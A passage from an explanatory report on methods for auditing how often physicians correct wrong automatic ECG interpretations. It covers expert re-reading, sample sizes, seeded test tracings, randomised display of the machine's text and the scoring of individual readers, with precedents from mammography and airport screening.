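Even a few mistakes by the experts distort the result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are wrong and physicians corrected 70 of them, a true correction rate of 70%. If the experts also fault 2% of the 900 correct reports, and the physicians had rightly left those 18 unchanged, the auditor will count 70 corrections out of 118 errors, or 59%. Counting a report as wrong only when both experts independently fault it would remove most of these false errors, but it would also exclude subtle errors that only one expert noticed, which would make the physicians look better.

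Experts also work under different conditions from the physicians they are judging. They usually lack the patient's history, which can change how a cardiologist reads an ECG, but they know they are looking for mistakes. In *In-depth Retrospective Review of Originally Negative Screening Mammograms*, radiologists re-examined earlier mammograms that had been read as clear, from women with confirmed breast cancer. They judged that 19% showed a clearly visible tumour, but only 12% when they went by the images alone. According to the paper, the review itself probably sharpened the radiologists' attention, so a tumour that seemed obvious to them had not necessarily been missed through carelessness.

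Blinded re-reading raises few ethical problems, but the auditor will find wrong diagnoses in the records of real patients. Someone has to correct the records and tell the treating physicians, because some of these patients may be taking an anticoagulant they don't need.

### How many tracings to re-read

The number of machine errors needed to estimate a correction rate is

n = p × (1 − p) × (1.96 ÷ d)²

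where p is the expected correction rate, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. For a rate near 70% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this is 0.7 × 0.3 × 19.6², or about 81 errors. If one machine report in ten is wrong, the experts have to re-read about 810 tracings to find them.

At one minute per reading, two experts would need 27 hours in total. If they disagreed as often as the physicians who read the schoolchildren's ECGs, a third would need about four more hours to settle the disagreements. A hospital could manage that, though it is not a trivial amount of work. Halving the margin to 5 points would take four times as many errors (323) and about 3,230 tracings.

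The 810 re-reads also provide a good estimate of the needless-edit rate, because about 729 of the reports will be correct. If physicians changed 3% of those, the margin of error would be about 1.2 points.

The number of re-reads needed depends heavily on what counts as an error. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* applied a strict standard and faulted 39.5% of machine reports. At that rate, about 205 re-reads would be enough, but many of the errors would be minor. A department interested only in false atrial fibrillation would need about 900 reports with that label if the program is wrong on 9% of them, which is close to the share that Lindow and colleagues found for atrial fibrillation and flutter together. The department would need 81,000 tracings to study blocked arteries missed in ECGs labeled "normal", if the critics' estimate of 1 in 1,000 is right, and blinded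 re-reading is impractical for errors that rare.

### Seeded errors

An auditor can avoid searching for errors by putting known ones in the queue. A safe version would work like this:

1. The department picks archived tracings on which the program really was wrong and the truth is well established, for example by an angiogram. It adds an equal number on which the program was right, so that an unfamiliar patient isn't a clue.
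2. Staff give each tracing a fictitious name and number, keep the program's original text, and attach an earlier ECG where they can.
3. The system slips the tests into the ordinary queue a few at a time over several months.
4. The physician reads and signs as usual, and the system diverts the signed report before it can reach a patient's record, trigger a bill or alert a ward.
5. The auditor counts how many wrong statements the physician corrected and how many correct ones the physician changed.

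Putting a false statement on a real patient's tracing would take less preparation, but it could cause harm even if the system intercepted the signed report, because a treating physician may act on the text before it is confirmed.

The closest precedent comes from breast screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital over nine months. The researchers invented patient details and blocked the official reports. Radiologists were told that a case was a test only when they tried to enter an abnormal result for it. No radiologist reported recognising a test case.

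The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers on average. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed, and at least one found each of the other eight. The radiologists therefore had the skill to see many of the cancers they had missed at work.

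An ECG department could use the same two steps to find out why its physicians miss errors. If they overlook small P waves both in the queue and in an open test, they probably need training. If they find them in the test but not in the queue, the cause lies in how they work through the queue, though they may still have looked at each ECG before signing. Evans and colleagues attribute missed cancers in screening to the rarity of cancer, because people who seldom find something tend to stop searching sooner. Cancers made up about 1% of the mammograms in the clinic and half of those in the laboratory. Machine errors are much more common than 1%, so this effect should be weaker for ECGs in general, but it could be strong for blocked arteries on ECGs that the computer labels "normal". Seeding is also the practical way to study those cases, because it requires 81 proven examples instead of 81,000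 re-reads.

#### When readers notice the test

Airports have used seeded tests on a far larger scale. Their X-ray machines project stored images of bombs, guns and knives onto scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer spots them. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 officers at one European airport. They compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who scored better on the projected images also caught more real items, so seeded tests can reflect how well people detect real threats. But officers found a smaller share of the items in the covert tests (79%) than of the projected images.

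One reason may be that some projected images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 of them and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was only 8% for images projected onto packed bags, so convincing tests are possible. An ECG test would look similarly fake if it printed "atrial fibrillation" over a regular rhythm with obvious P waves. Using the program's own past mistakes as tests avoids this, though a physician might still notice that a patient has no other records.

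The airport's officers knew about the monitoring, and airports use it partly to keep them alert. Physicians who know that the queue contains tests will probably be more careful too. That is good for patients, but it means the audit measures a department that is more careful than usual. To find out how much behaviour changed, an auditor could have blinded reviewers re-read ordinary reports from before and after the announcement.

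Keeping the tests secret would solve this problem but would deceive the staff. In the mammography study, an ethics board approved the plan, and all 14 radiologists agreed in writing to take part without knowing which cases were tests. The same arrangement should work for ECGs, but physicians who sign without looking have the most reason to refuse. A hospital could instead make seeding a standard part of quality control and notify all ECG readers in advance.

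Seeding test reports requires far less expert time than re-reading, since 81 reports with errors and 81 correct ones are enough for a department. Most of the work is in building convincing fictitious patients and making sure the system never releases a test report, because a released report could send staff looking for a patient who doesn't exist.

### Randomised display

Neither method shows how much the machine's text contributed to a miss. To measure that, an auditor has to vary when the physician sees the text. For each tracing, the system randomly either shows the machine statements immediately or hides them until the physician has entered a short reading. After seeing them, the physician can revise that reading before signing. Blinded experts then judge the final reports from both groups.

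If physicians normally sign a third of the reports without reviewing them, requiring them to read the tracing before seeing the computer's text should raise the correction rate sharply. It should make little difference if they already examine every tracing but can't see the small P waves. A sharp rise could also mean that physicians look at the tracing but see what the text has led them to expect, so the auditor would also need reading times to distinguish this from not looking.

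The group that reads the ECG before seeing the computer report also leaves a record of the physician's independent opinion, which ordinary archives lack. The auditor can count how often physicians abandoned a correct reading after seeing a wrong computer statement, and how often they corrected a wrong reading after seeing a correct statement.

Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, used a simple form of this design in their trial with residents. The best model for a hospital is a heart ultrasound trial at Cedars-Sinai, *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023). Cardiologists worked in their usual reporting software on 3,495 archived scans, starting from an estimate of how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The estimate came at random from either an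 AI program or a sonographer, the technician who records the scans, and the cardiologists mostly couldn't tell which.

The cardiologists changed the AI's estimate on 63.2% of the scans but moved it by more than 5 percentage points on only 16.8%, which is another reason not to treat every edit as a correction. Their final figure differed from the AI's estimate by 2.8 points on average, and from another cardiologist's earlier, independent reading of the same scan by 6.3. He et al. attribute this gap to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. Some of the gap could have other causes, such as the two cardiologists measuring different heartbeats. Every cardiologist in the trial was shown an initial estimate, so the trial had no group that recorded their own reading before seeing one.

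Randomised display is the most demanding of the three designs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the correction rate from 70% to 80%, an auditor needs about 290 machine errors in each group, or roughly 5,800 tracings in total if one in ten is wrong. Seeded errors would reduce that number. Physicians would also spend longer on each report and might resent working without the written diagnosis, which 14 of the 23 in the study by Grundgeiger and colleagues preferred to have.

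Temporarily hiding the machine's text poses little risk to patients if physicians always see it before signing and urgent alerts are exempt. The design fails if physicians can read the hidden text elsewhere, such as in the worklist or on a printed copy. Having to enter a reading also makes physicians look at the ECG, so the results for that group don't describe normal practice. If treating physicians take part, the auditor should record what they plan to do for the patient as well as what they write, because in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, a false machine statement affected only the planned treatment.

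### Scoring individual physicians

The 81 errors give one correction rate for the whole department. Measuring ten physicians separately with the same precision would take ten times as many re-reads, or 8,100, and more than 300 hours of expert time. Measuring the 104 physicians in the study by Chiu and colleagues would take about 84,000 re-reads.

Most physicians signed too few ECG reports for their individual correction rates to be measured reliably. The median physician had signed 177 reports in thirteen years, which would contain about 18 machine errors. A physician who corrects 70% of errors in the long run could easily correct anywhere from 49% to 91% of those 18.

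Airport data show how many seeded tests a fair ranking might require. Buser and colleagues calculated reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than chance. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 214 tests per officer on average, and reaching 0.9 took 481. The number of tests needed grew over the four years because most officers' scores rose towards the maximum, which made the officers harder to tell apart. Cardiologists may differ more than airport officers do, in which case fewer tests would be enough.

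Identifying a physician who never looks at the tracings takes much less auditing than ranking all physicians. Someone who corrects 70% of machine errors would miss five in a row only about once in 400 times, so leaving five clear errors in place is enough to justify a closer look. An auditor could find five such errors in about 50 re-reads or plant them in the queue. This test won't catch someone who reads most tracings and signs the rest without looking.

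An open test can also score individuals, because everyone can read the same cases. In British breast screening, *Are abnormalities missed in the PERFORMS self-assessment scheme* (Chen, Dong and Gale, 2014) analysed three rounds of 120 difficult cases, each read by about 700 people. Average cancer detection ranged from 82% to 93%. These scores measure what people can do when they know they are being tested, and the radiologists in the American study missed far more at work than in the laboratory.

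Some research ECG laboratories already test their readers regularly. *Assessment tools for unrecognized myocardial infarction* describes a reading centre at Wake Forest University whose staff take quality-control examinations every quarter and retrain if necessary. *Quality Control Measures over 30 Years in a Multicenter Clinical Study* covers a long-running diabetes study whose ECG centre checks every quarter how well its readers agree with each other and with their own earlier readings. *Z-score for benchmarking reader competence in a central ECG laboratory* (2009) proposes a pass mark for measuring the QT interval. Twenty-four experts measured 200 ECGs, and a new reader's measurements must be, on average, no further from the experts' mean than those of the most divergent expert. No hospital appears to have published a regular audit of this kind for the physicians who confirm its routine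 ECG reports.
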